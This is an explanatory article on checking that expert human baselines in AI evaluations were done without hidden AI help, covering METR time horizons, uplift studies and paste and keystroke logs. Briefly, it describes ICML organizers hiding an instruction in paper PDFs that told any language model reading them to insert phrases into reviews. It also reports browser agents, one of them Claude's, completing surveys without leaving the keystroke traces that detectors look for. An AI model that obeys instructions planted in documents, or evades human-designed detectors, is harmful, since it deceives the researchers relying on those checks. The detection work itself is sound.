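# Verifying that expert human baselines in AI evaluations were produced without AI assistance

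## What a human baseline is and what "without AI" means

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks that researchers give to an AI model. Without one, a model's score is hard to interpret. A model that solves 60 out of 100 programming problems could be well ahead of a working programmer or well behind, and researchers can find out by giving programmers the same problems. A person who attempts the tasks for this purpose is called a baseliner, and a baseliner's single attempt at one task is called a run.

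Claims of "superhuman" performance depend on comparisons with human baselines, and so do estimates of how much of an engineer's work a model could take over. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 published baselines in *Position* and argue that researchers, users and policymakers need baselines to interpret test results. Most such comparisons assume that the people worked without AI. Researchers could largely take that for granted in 2020, but chatbots are now easy to open in a browser, and many baseliners work remotely on their own computers. Hidden assistance is AI use that the study forbids and the baseliner does not disclose. Researchers have to decide what to forbid before anyone can look for hidden assistance, and that decision is less obvious than it sounds.

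### One task from start to finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives munge_data, a task rated at 56 minutes, as an example of about an hour's work. The baseliner receives data in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and has to write a Python script that converts it from one layout to another. The baseliner has to infer the conversion rules from example files.

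Kwa and most of the co-authors did this work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. For a task like this, METR hires a contractor with professional experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. These contractors have about five years of experience on average. The contractor works in the same software environment as METR's AI agents, which are models with tools for running commands and editing files over many steps. METR records the contractor's screen and audio so that staff can check for cheating. It pays a bonus for success and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. A program scores the submitted script. If the score reaches a preset target, the run is a success and its duration counts toward the task's rating. METR discards failed runs and runs with other problems, such as the use of disallowed AI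 tools. For the set of tasks that includes munge_data, 286 successful runs remained out of roughly 460 attempts.

Runs like these measure human accuracy and completion time. Accuracy is the share of runs, or of answers in a question-and-answer test, that people get right. Completion time is the working time a baseliner needs to finish a task successfully. Some studies report both. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote puzzles that people find easy and models sometimes fail, and had four people answer each of 315 of them. People answered correctly 80.3% of the time, with a median solving time of 1.5 minutes. The puzzles need no special knowledge, so these figures measure ordinary competence rather than expert performance.

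### From completion time to time horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which researchers predict the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The calculation starts with a set of tasks that take humans from seconds to many hours. An agent attempts each task several times, and its success rate tends to fall as human completion time increases. METR fits a smooth curve to these results, and the human completion time where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

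METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of current measurements, lists a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it took human baseliners, not how long GPT-5 can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

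Measured horizons therefore depend heavily on the human times. The rating for munge_data, for example, is used to calculate the horizon of every model that attempts the task. Human data are scarcest for the longer tasks, which are now needed to measure the best models. Most of METR's longer tasks had no baseline in January 2026, according to METR (2026), a note on the method's limitations by one of its lead authors. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

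Even when baseliners are honest, the completion time assigned to a task depends on conventions for choosing baseliners, averaging their times and handling failed runs. Where several people succeed at a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. Runs of 40 and 90 minutes give 60 minutes, against an ordinary average of 65, so a single slow run raises the rating less. Ordinary averages would be about 25% higher across the tasks. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. Counting failed runs would raise the estimates, since a person giving up after three hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that, though METR found that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The note estimates that choices like these could change a time horizon by a factor of more than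 1.25. The lead author argues that consistency matters most, which seems right, but hidden AI assistance makes the baselines inconsistent because it affects only some runs, and the researchers don't know which.

### Why the comparison needs unassisted people

Suppose a baseliner gives munge_data to a chatbot, checks the result and submits it after 15 minutes. The script works and the recorded time is accurate, but the record reflects the combined work of a person and a model. If METR compares a second model with that record, it is partly comparing one model with another. The 15 minutes also don't measure how much human work the task requires, which is the purpose of the rating.

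AI assistance can distort a baseline's score as well as its time, even when everyone knows it was used. RE-Bench, another set of tasks that METR uses, consists of seven machine learning research problems. Its baseliners came from the same pool of professionals and had eight hours to get the best score they could on each problem, with access to AI tools. Kwa and colleagues set the score a model has to reach at the average from runs that lasted seven to nine hours, and they acknowledge that AI may have biased those scores upward. If it did, a model could match an unassisted expert and still be counted as failing.

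An openly AI-assisted baseline can still be legitimate. A company that already gives its engineers coding agents may not care how they would do without them. Its managers want to know whether an autonomous agent can match an engineer who has the usual tools, so the engineers in the baseline should have them too.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) includes a human baseline in which participants could use AI. In the benchmark, a model does the job of an applied scientist by interviewing a simulated business user, working out what the user needs, and building an AI agent to meet that need. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with their own agent, which also ran on Opus 4.8. Because both sides had access to the same model, the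 difference between their results is a rough measure of what the person adds.

On average, the people scored higher on four tasks and the agent on three. On a task about checking supplier invoices, both people scored 0.99 and the agent averaged 0.72, while on slide decks the people averaged 0.54 and the agent 0.70. The people also drew out 83% of the requirements that the simulated user revealed only on request, compared with 65% for the best model. Two people per task is a very small sample, and the two sides did not use the model in the same way. Claude Code generally got better results than the researchers' own framework did with the same model, so some of the human lead may be due to the software.

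These figures are no use as evidence about unassisted experts. Yet Srivastava and colleagues introduce them by saying that "non-AI baselines are rare" in benchmarks for agents. They presumably mean that a person was in charge, but a reader who takes the phrase literally will conclude that the participants worked without AI.

### Where assistance begins

Researchers who want baseliners to work without AI have to decide what counts as AI, and a baseliner on the munge_data task would face that question within minutes.

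Suppose a baseliner searches the web for the Python function that reads nested JSON, and the search engine shows an AI-written summary with working code above the links. The baseliner has now read a model's answer without opening a chatbot, and perhaps without wanting the summary. Banning search engines would prevent this, but nearly every programmer uses them and some tasks require them (one of METR's one-minute tasks consists of looking up facts on Wikipedia). A milder rule could permit search and tell the baseliner to turn the summaries off.

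Older code completion tools list the functions available at a given point in the code, without using a language model. In newer ones, a language model proposes the next line or a whole function, and the baseliner accepts it with a keystroke. A ban on "AI tools" presumably covers the newer kind, but a baseliner who has had it switched on for two years may not think of it as a tool.

Permission to translate can amount to permission to open a chatbot, because much translation software now runs on language models and chatbots translate well. Translation itself seems relatively harmless when a baseliner whose first language is not English uses it to read the instructions, since reading English is not the skill under test.

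Chatbots seem a clear case of AI assistance, though people use them for anything from explaining an error message to writing the complete script. Coding agents are the clearest case, because an agent can read the example files, infer the conversion rules, write the script and test it while the baseliner watches.

One reasonable way to sort these cases is by how much of the tested skill the tool supplies. On munge_data, the skill is inferring the rules and turning them into code. A translator supplies none of that, while an agent can supply all of it. This test works tolerably well for accuracy but less well for completion time, because baseliners spend much of a run on things other than the tested skill. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs and found that their professional baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how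 to do port forwarding (a way of redirecting network traffic). On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners also spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions and understanding how to submit. A search summary or a chatbot's explanation shortens these parts of the run, so it can reduce completion time even when the baseliner would have succeeded without it. A study that measures time therefore needs a stricter rule than one that measures only accuracy.

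### Four rules from 2026

Published human baselines vary widely. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people 153 questions on topics such as planning, social understanding and knowledge of one's own limits. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used paid participants from the online platform Prolific to test whether people and AI together judge better than either alone. Of these two baselines and the two above, only the one in AppSci-Bench comes close to measuring experts at their own work.

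| Study | Who took part | What they could use | What the researchers ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Four people per puzzle, no expertise needed | Pen and paper or a plain scratchpad | Language models, web search, calculators, code, word and character counters, copy-paste, writing assistants |
| Li and colleagues | 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students, 12 IT engineers | Pen and paper, calculators, dictionaries, translation software | AI chatbots, search engines, other outside help |
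| Srivastava and colleagues | Two applied scientists per task | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Access to the benchmark's own code repository |
| Xu and colleagues | 420 fact checkers, not specialists in the subjects | The internet and AI tools | Exclusive reliance on AI; copy and paste |

The rule in *Humanity's First Exam* is the easiest to follow, and its principle is clear. The models had no tools, so the people had none either. The rule also suits the puzzles. One asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and several others require only counting or simple arithmetic, which a character counter or calculator could do. The calculator that Li and colleagues permitted would ruin some of these puzzles. The rule doesn't work for longer technical tasks, though, since nobody can write and test the munge_data script on paper. METR starts from the same principle of equal conditions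 but has a different rule, under which people generally get the same tools as the agents.

*AwarenessBench* describes a ban on AI tools, search engines and any external assistance, but the handout for participants was worded more loosely. It prohibited the use of AI tools or search engines "to look up answers to questions directly". A participant who asked a chatbot to explain a concept or restate a confusing question would have broken the rule in the paper. Whether that also broke the rule in the handout is debatable, because the handout told people to work independently but also permitted translation tools for looking up "basic concepts". The difference could matter, because very little use of AI would be enough to change whether the best model or the engineers came out ahead. The model scored 66.8 on the questions that people answered, and the engineers averaged 66.7. There is no sign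 that anyone exploited the looser wording.

Xu and colleagues call their basic human condition "unassisted", meaning that participants got neither of the two forms of AI help designed for the study. They could still consult AI, provided they did not rely on it exclusively. It is hard to know what this rule excludes, since someone who asks a chatbot, reads its answer and agrees has arguably complied. The rule may also partly explain one of the paper's main results, that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, because participants who consulted a chatbot would sometimes have repeated its mistakes.

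### Unclear rules, accidents and concealment

Participants may use AI in a baseline that was supposed to exclude it because the rule was unclear, because they broke it by accident, or because they deliberately concealed their use. The effect on completion time can be identical in all three cases, but researchers should respond to each differently.

When the rule is unclear, a baseliner can fairly read the instructions as permitting their AI use. The participant who asked a chatbot to explain a concept under the *AwarenessBench* handout would be an example. That person has hidden nothing, and it would be unfair to call them a cheat. Because the fault lies in the instructions, it may affect any run in the study, and discarding one participant's data does not fix it. Clearer wording would fix it only for future runs.

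In an accidental breach, the baseliner means to follow a clear rule but breaks it by mistake. For example, an AI search summary appears before they can look away, or their editor completes a function because they forgot to change a setting. If they don't report it, it still counts as hidden assistance, because the term covers any forbidden and undisclosed use, whether or not it was intentional. But they would probably mention it if asked a specific enough question. "Did your editor suggest whole lines of code?" is more likely to elicit a report than "Did you use AI?" Researchers can also prevent some accidents by fixing the settings in advance.

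A baseliner may also understand the rule but deliberately break it and hide the fact, for instance by running a coding agent on a second computer and typing its script into the first by hand. A bonus for fast success gives them a reason to do this. Clearer instructions will not stop them, and they will lie on a questionnaire, so the researchers need evidence that does not depend on the baseliner's word.

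## What a remote study can and cannot observe

Researchers who want evidence that doesn't depend on the baseliner's word have to collect it somewhere between the baseliner's desk and the study's server. If the munge_data contractor worked from home on a personal laptop, researchers could collect data at several points along that path, but the easiest to reach would be those furthest from the contractor.

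### From the desk to the server

Much of this data comes from an interaction log, a machine record of a participant's keystrokes, pastes, window changes and other actions, with the time of each. The table is ordered from the participant's desk to the finished answer.

| Observation point | What researchers can record | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The room | Phones, other computers and other people, if a camera or an observer is there | Everything, if neither is there |
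| The baseliner's computer | Open programs, websites and chatbot windows, if screen recording or monitoring software is running | Second devices, and any monitor outside the recording |
| A web form | Typing and pasting in its text boxes, successive drafts, time away from the page | What the baseliner did while away, and where pasted text came from |
| A terminal connection to the study's server | Commands, file changes, program output and their times | Other windows on the baseliner's computer |
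| The study's own AI tools | Prompts and replies | Every other chatbot |
| The submission | The answer and its arrival time | How the baseliner produced it |

Some studies record little more than completion times. Kelly and colleagues logged these for their puzzles, but in their account of the baseline they describe no check on whether participants obeyed the ban on language models. A chatbot would have saved little time on such short puzzles, though it could still have changed an answer. Participants would have much more to gain from using one on an hour-long programming task.

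When a task runs on a remote server, the baseliner may connect through SSH, a standard protocol for running commands on a remote machine. The server receives what the baseliner types, so researchers can reconstruct the commands and the state of the files at each moment. But if the baseliner writes a script in an editor on their laptop and uploads it, the server receives only the finished file. That file can look identical whether the baseliner spent 40 minutes writing it or a chatbot produced it in ten seconds. The only difference is the delay before the upload, which the baseliner can extend by waiting.

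Researchers can also block or log the server's own internet traffic. This would expose a coding agent that runs on the server and calls a model elsewhere, but not a chatbot on the laptop, because the laptop's internet traffic doesn't pass through the server.

A web form can record when the baseliner switches to another tab or window, which an SSH server cannot do. However, browsers don't let a page read what is in other tabs, so researchers might see that the baseliner left for 90 seconds but not why.

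Screen recording fills much of this gap when it is running. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a study of debugging, asked participants to share their screens. One member of the group without AI forgot to do so but still submitted the corrected programs, and the study concluded that the participants had complied. That may well be right, since they were volunteers with no reward for doing well, but for that one person the conclusion rests only on the submitted programs.

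Only the first row of the table covers a phone lying next to the keyboard. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) had researchers attend every session of its programming study to stop people in the no-AI groups from using phones. The researchers also reviewed the videos participants had recorded, and they excluded one person from the no-AI groups who had used AI. Using both checks made sense because an observer can't watch every screen in a room and a screen recording doesn't show a phone.

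### What a clean log is worth

A log without any sign of AI is reassuring only if hidden assistance would probably have left a sign. Suppose that 10% of runs involve hidden assistance, that the log never raises suspicion about an honest run, and that a fraction *d* of the assisted runs leave a trace. Among the runs with clean logs, the share that were assisted is then

0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.1 × *d*).

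Suppose 10% of runs are AI-assisted and unassisted runs never leave a trace of AI use in the log. If nine in ten assisted runs leave a trace, 1.1% of runs with clean logs are assisted, so a clean log is strong evidence that a run was unassisted. If only two in ten do, the share is 8.2%, and a clean log is barely better than no log. If everyone who cheats does so on a phone and types the result by hand, no assisted run leaves a trace and the share stays at 10%.

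Researchers rarely know *d*. They could estimate it by asking some people to use AI covertly and counting how many of those runs leave a trace, but the estimate would depend on how hard those people tried to hide their AI use.

A server log is especially weak evidence of whether a baseliner used AI, because honest work also includes long pauses. A baseliner who has typed nothing for ten minutes may be reading the instructions, or may be photographing the example files with a phone and asking a chatbot for the conversion rules. The log of a good programmer working honestly would look much the same as the log of someone using the chatbot, with a pause, then some steady typing with a few mistakes, then a test.

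### Logging the study's own AI tools

Uplift studies have the same problem. They measure how much access to AI changes human performance by comparing people who have AI tools with a control group that is not allowed to use them. If members of the control group secretly use AI, the comparison fails because their results no longer show how people perform without AI.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave in silico (computer-based) biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Control participants could search the web but not use language models, and had to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid AI summaries.

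The other participants used models from several companies through a platform run by the researchers. The platform logged every query except those to Gemini Deep Research, a tool that writes long research reports, and participants submitted those reports separately. The log would expose a control participant who asked the platform's models for help. But a participant who wanted to cheat would probably use a chatbot outside the platform, where the researchers weren't monitoring. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such use.

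The paper's case for trusting the control group rests on incentives. Most participants in the written tasks were in-person staff on hourly pay with no performance bonus, so they had "little to no incentive to cheat". This is sensible, but it applies only to most of the ten participants who did the written and multiple-choice tasks. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and did the coding tasks, were also paid hourly, at $50, but the paper doesn't describe them as in-person staff. Hourly pay removes the reward for finishing early, but participants could still have been tempted to use AI because the tasks were frustrating. Control participants got only about 5% of their answers right.

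The control group's low score is some evidence of compliance. Participants with AI got over 17% right, and on one coding task they averaged 0.778 against 0.167 for the control group. Gaps that wide would be hard to explain if most of the control group had been consulting chatbots, but a few people could have done so without it showing in the scores.

The result of the long virology task is harder to interpret. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with AI scored 0.534, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI added little because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. Hidden AI use in the control group would also have made AI appear less helpful. Nothing suggests that this happened, but no one could distinguish the two explanations from the platform's log.

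The study also trusted participants to record their time accurately, since they ran their own timers and paused them for breaks. Every 30 minutes they had to submit their best guess and their confidence in it, which gave researchers a rough view of progress. A jump from a poor guess to a complete answer might raise suspicion of AI use, although people do sometimes solve a problem in half an hour on their own.

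Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The paper's description of this expert baseline includes the rule but no method for checking whether the experts followed it.

### Logging the browser page

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recorded what happened on the task page. Their 1,174 participants were adults in Argentina with varied levels of education, not experts. Each answered an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. The page included an AI assistant for one group but not for the control group. The instructions told everyone to stay on the page and not to consult outside sources or ask other people for help.

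The temptation was probably stronger than in the biology study, because the best-performing third of each group earned 25,000 pesos (about $18) for roughly 20 minutes of work, when the minimum wage was 1,610 pesos an hour.

The platform recorded each time a participant left the page, displayed a reminder that this was against the rules, and saved a copy of the draft every minute. During the task, 31% of the control group left the page, compared with 19% of the participants who had an AI assistant. Those with an assistant had much less reason to look for another, which suggests that many exits had nothing to do with AI.

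Cruces and colleagues therefore looked for a second sign among the control participants who had left. For 6% of the control group, the drafts or final answer contained fairly direct evidence, such as emojis, bullet-point formatting or pieces of a chatbot conversation. For another 7%, the draft had grown within a minute by about as much as the drafts of people who used the built-in assistant. They put the total at 13%.

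The true figure could be lower, because the 13% could include participants who wrote the reply in a word processor and pasted it in without having used AI. It could also be higher, because the method covers only people who left the page, which excludes anyone who read a chatbot's reply on a phone and typed it out. Cruces and colleagues point out that paraphrasing defeats the minute-by-minute copies only if the AI's text never enters the answer box, but someone copying selectively from a phone can easily meet that condition.

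### How often participants use AI

The best-known estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), published about half a year after ChatGPT was released. The researchers hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to condense abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words, at $1 per summary. Removing duplicates left 46 summaries. The instructions asked for high quality and didn't mention AI, so workers who used it broke no stated rule.

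To estimate how many did, Veselovsky and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. They trained it on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and on 320 that they had generated with ChatGPT from the same instructions. It correctly classified 99% of the held-out test summaries. They then ran it on the 46 new ones. It rated 21 (46%) as more likely synthetic than human, and 15 of those (33% of all 46) as at least 98% likely to be synthetic.

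The published range of 33 to 46% therefore reflects the difference between two cut-offs, not the statistical uncertainty, which is much larger because the sample is so small. The 95% confidence interval is 20% to 45% for the strict cut-off and 31% to 61% for the loose one.

A log of keystrokes and pastes gave the researchers a partial check. Workers had typed only five of the 46 summaries entirely in the box, and the classifier labeled all five as human. The other 41 involved pasting, which alone was weak evidence of AI use because many workers had pasted phrases from the original abstract. But of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, the classifier labeled ten as synthetic, which is consistent with the pasted text having come from a chatbot.

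The result is good evidence that many workers on one platform used AI for a task well suited to it. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up on Prolific, found a similar rate of 33 to 35%, depending on the estimation method, among 161 workers who received no instructions about AI. In a second experiment, directly asking workers not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image they could not copy lowered the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The 15.9% figure is more relevant to a study that forbids AI.

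*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a lower rate in more recent data from Prolific, covering 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. About 9% gave answers consistent with using AI or some other outside source, despite measures to deter this. The researchers looked for people who had pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer presses about as many keys as someone who writes their own, so the 9% largely excludes retyped answers. The tasks, rules and methods all differed from those behind the earlier rate of a third, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

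*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had observed AI-written responses. This 44% doesn't measure the share of workers who used AI, because a researcher who noticed one such answer among thousands counts the same as one who noticed hundreds.

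The 44 also includes only respondents who noticed AI use, so it may be too low. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had noticed it, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. The most common signals were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of the 44. Both signals require judgment. Only nine of the 44 had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. However, people who consider AI use a problem were probably more likely to answer the survey, as Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge, which would push the share up.

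### From crowd workers to experts

There are few direct estimates for experts. The closest come from skilled people in studies other than human baselines for AI evaluations.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less about a new software library when they use AI. They used crowd-work platforms to recruit only people who wrote Python at least weekly, and more than half of those in the main study had at least seven years of coding experience. In a first pilot with 39 people, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. The coding platform recorded when they copied the instructions and pasted code back in. Shen and Tamkin then made the ban more explicit, but about 25% of the no-AI group still used AI in a second pilot with 107 people.

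The researchers could not record screens on the first crowd-work platform, so they moved to one where they could. In two further pilots of 20 people each, the recordings showed no AI use in the control group. The recording may have deterred people, or the second platform may have had more compliant workers. Some may also have switched to using AI on their phones. The pilots can't separate these explanations, but they show that many experienced programmers will break an explicit rule under some conditions.

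*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found much less forbidden AI use in its trial. METR's reviewers saw it in three of 54 screen recordings of work where AI was not allowed, or about 6%.

The largest group of experts known to have broken a ban on AI assistance were peer reviewers, not study participants. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML, a major machine learning conference, assigned some of its reviewers to a policy that banned language models. Everyone under the ban had chosen it or said they would accept it. The organizers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any language model reading it to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. They found 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers under the ban, that a model had helped to write.

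That was about 1% of all reviews, but the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. The organizers don't report that rate. The trick works only when a reviewer gives the PDF to a model and leaves the phrases in the review. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless cases, but they put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

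These cases make it hard to assume that experts comply just because they are experts. But the rates of AI use found in crowd work don't directly apply to experts either, partly because the two groups are paid differently. A Mechanical Turk worker paid $1 per summary would have quadrupled their hourly income by finishing in one minute instead of four. An expert paid by the hour gains nothing comparable from working faster, though METR's bonuses for success and speed restore some of that incentive.

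Concern for reputation probably deters a contractor who wants more work from the same client, at least if the contractor thinks the client might find out. It did not deter everyone at ICML, where 398 of the reviewers caught had their own papers under consideration, which the organizers rejected.

Hidden AI assistance takes different forms in short and long tasks. A baseliner can complete a four-minute summary by entering a single prompt and pasting the reply. During a task of several hours, a baseliner has dozens of chances to ask small questions about an error message or an unfamiliar command, and may never paste anything. Methods that look for pasted text would miss most of this help, so their results for short writing tasks are weak evidence of how often experts get help during long technical ones.

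Habit may matter most for programmers. An expert who normally asks a chatbot about every error message has to resist doing so for a whole run. In the Prolific follow-up, workers who often used language models in daily life were 18.7% more likely to use one for the task. Nine of the 155 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it, which the survey didn't forbid.

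## Paste, keystroke and tab-switching records

The page or editor in which a baseliner types can easily record every paste, key press and switch away from the window. Researchers have used these records to look for hidden assistance in surveys and essays and, less often, in programming. The resulting rules seem to work fairly well on survey answers but are much harder to apply to expert technical work, where honest people routinely paste.

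### How the recording works

A study's web page can include a JavaScript program that runs in the participant's browser. Whenever the participant presses a key, clicks, copies or pastes, the program sends a description of the event to the study's server.

Crossley, Holmes and colleagues built a logger of this kind for an essay-writing experiment (*Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, 2024). For each event, it records when the key was pressed and released, the cursor position, the pause since the previous event and the exact change to the text. It also labels the change, for instance as typing, deletion or pasting. A researcher can replay the writing of an essay from such a log.

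The program can read both the text a participant copies and the text they paste. Comparing the two shows whether the participant moved text within the page or brought it in from outside. Some studies store less. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), an experiment on preparing for negotiations, blocked pasting on most screens. On the screens for written answers, it logged each paste's destination and number of characters, which don't show where the text came from.

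The browser also triggers the program when the participant leaves the survey window and when they return, which shows how many times they left and for how long.

Code editors can keep similar records. *Evolving with AI* (2026) analyzed logs of 800 professional developers who used JetBrains editors. It counted a paste as external if the developer had not first copied something inside the editor, so a paste from a programming language's documentation counts the same as one from a chatbot.

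### Xu and Malkin's rules

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested these records on an online survey about drones and privacy. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 US adults, divided them among five conditions on two platforms, and paid them $15 an hour. The participants were ordinary survey-takers, not experts.

| Condition | Platform | People | Flagged as suspected AI users |
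|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Five-minute survey | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Ten-minute survey | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five-minute survey with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five-minute survey with copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | Paste rules could not apply |

A single copy or paste meant little, since 30.7% of participants in the first four conditions did one or the other at least once. Xu and Malkin therefore looked for the sequence of actions that a chatbot usually requires:

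1. The participant copies at least ten words of survey text, presumably to give a question to the chatbot.
2. The participant pastes at least ten words that came from outside the survey, presumably the chatbot's reply.

The first rule flags only people who both copy survey text and paste outside text. It doesn't flag someone who copies their own draft into a grammar checker, because they haven't copied survey text, or someone who quotes the question in their answer, because they haven't pasted outside text. The ten-word minimum excludes small edits.

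A participant can get around this rule by giving the chatbot a screenshot instead of copying text. The second rule therefore ignores copying and flags anyone who pastes at least once per open question, which meant three pastes in the five-minute survey. Xu and Malkin kept the threshold at three for the longer survey, although it had three more open questions.

The pasted text can also reveal its source. One participant pasted an answer containing the words "Ask ChatGPT", which appear on a button in ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting, so they remained only in the paste record.

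Xu and Malkin also counted the participants who admitted at the end of the survey that they had used AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted it, but 38.8% of participants on Mechanical Turk did, and the paste rules had already flagged 89.5% of those who admitted it.

The Mechanical Turk rate is so high that it may reflect something other than ordinary workers using chatbots. About 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which could mean some were working together.

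### Flags without ground truth

Nobody knows which of these participants used AI. Xu and Malkin inspected the answers and records by hand, derived their rules from what they saw, and found that the paste rules and admissions together covered every answer they had suspected. That doesn't measure the rules' accuracy, because the rules and the suspicions came from the same inspection. The 8% and 83.7% are flagging rates, which may include people who didn't use AI and miss some who did.

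Xu and Malkin tried to get ground truth in a pilot by randomly assigning 88 student volunteers to use or not use a language model. But the students behaved differently from online participants, who often browsed other websites during the survey.

The lack of ground truth also limits the tests of other signals, because those tests compare flagged participants with everyone else. Flagged participants switched tabs more often, as one would expect of people who paste from another window. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left the page at least as many times as there were open questions. This rule agreed with the main rules for 79.9% of the 199 participants, but a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 76.9%, because the main rules flagged only 46 people. The tab-switching rule's F1 score was .545, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the rule's flags that fell on those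 46 people with the share of the 46 that it caught.

Mouse clicks were useless, with averages of 71.8 for suspects and 69.1 for the others.

Suspects also took longer, with a median of 606.5 seconds against 372. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .118), so it doesn't show that AI slowed anyone down. Researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues named speed as one of their two most common signs of AI use, but a filter for unusually fast answers would probably have missed most of these suspects.

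The published percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific. The differences in time and tab switching could therefore be differences between the two platforms.

### When paste is disabled

Disabling copy and paste produced poor results on Mechanical Turk. About 29% of participants gave very low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% had no keystroke data, although everyone in the other conditions had some. Xu and Malkin suspect that the people without data had altered or switched off the recording program and could then paste freely.

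They estimate that at least 27.5% of participants in this condition may have used AI. That is far below 83.7%, but the two figures come from different methods, because the usual rules rely on pastes and this condition had none. Disabling paste removes the most useful signal in the log and gives a determined user a reason to retype the text or tamper with the page. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving paste enabled and recording its use.

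An answer that appears without any paste or keyboard events can be a warning sign, because it is hard to explain as human typing. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial browser agents (AI systems that operate web pages) attempt the survey. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, which the log recorded. Anthropic's Claude agent filled in the boxes without producing any paste or keyboard events.

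### Counting false positives

A false positive is an unassisted run, or in this case an unassisted survey response, that a method flags as assisted. To count false positives, researchers need people they know worked without AI. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) had 211 people take a survey in person. Their typing test checked for unusually fast or uniform typing, too few keystrokes, and pasting patterns that people don't normally produce.

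The test flagged none of the 211, compared with 1.5% of participants on Prolific and 37% on Mechanical Turk. Zero false positives among 211 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.4%, which is still low. This is better evidence than agreement with a researcher's suspicions, at least for surveys.

The test is designed to catch agents that complete a whole survey, though, and it may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practice against them, also evaded the typing test every time. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so using it would lose money. That cost would do little to deter cheating on expert baselines, because someone earning a professional's hourly rate could easily afford it.

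### Ordinary pasting by experts

An honest contractor working on munge_data could trigger Xu and Malkin's first rule within ten minutes by copying a paragraph of the instructions into a notes file and pasting an example from the Python documentation. The second rule has no clear equivalent for this task, which has no open questions to count pastes against.

Programmers were pasting code long before chatbots. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) reports that 64% of surveyed visitors to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reused code from the site at least once a week. According to research by Kim and colleagues, cited in *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning* (2022), 74% of programmers' copies are shorter than a line and about a quarter are longer snippets.

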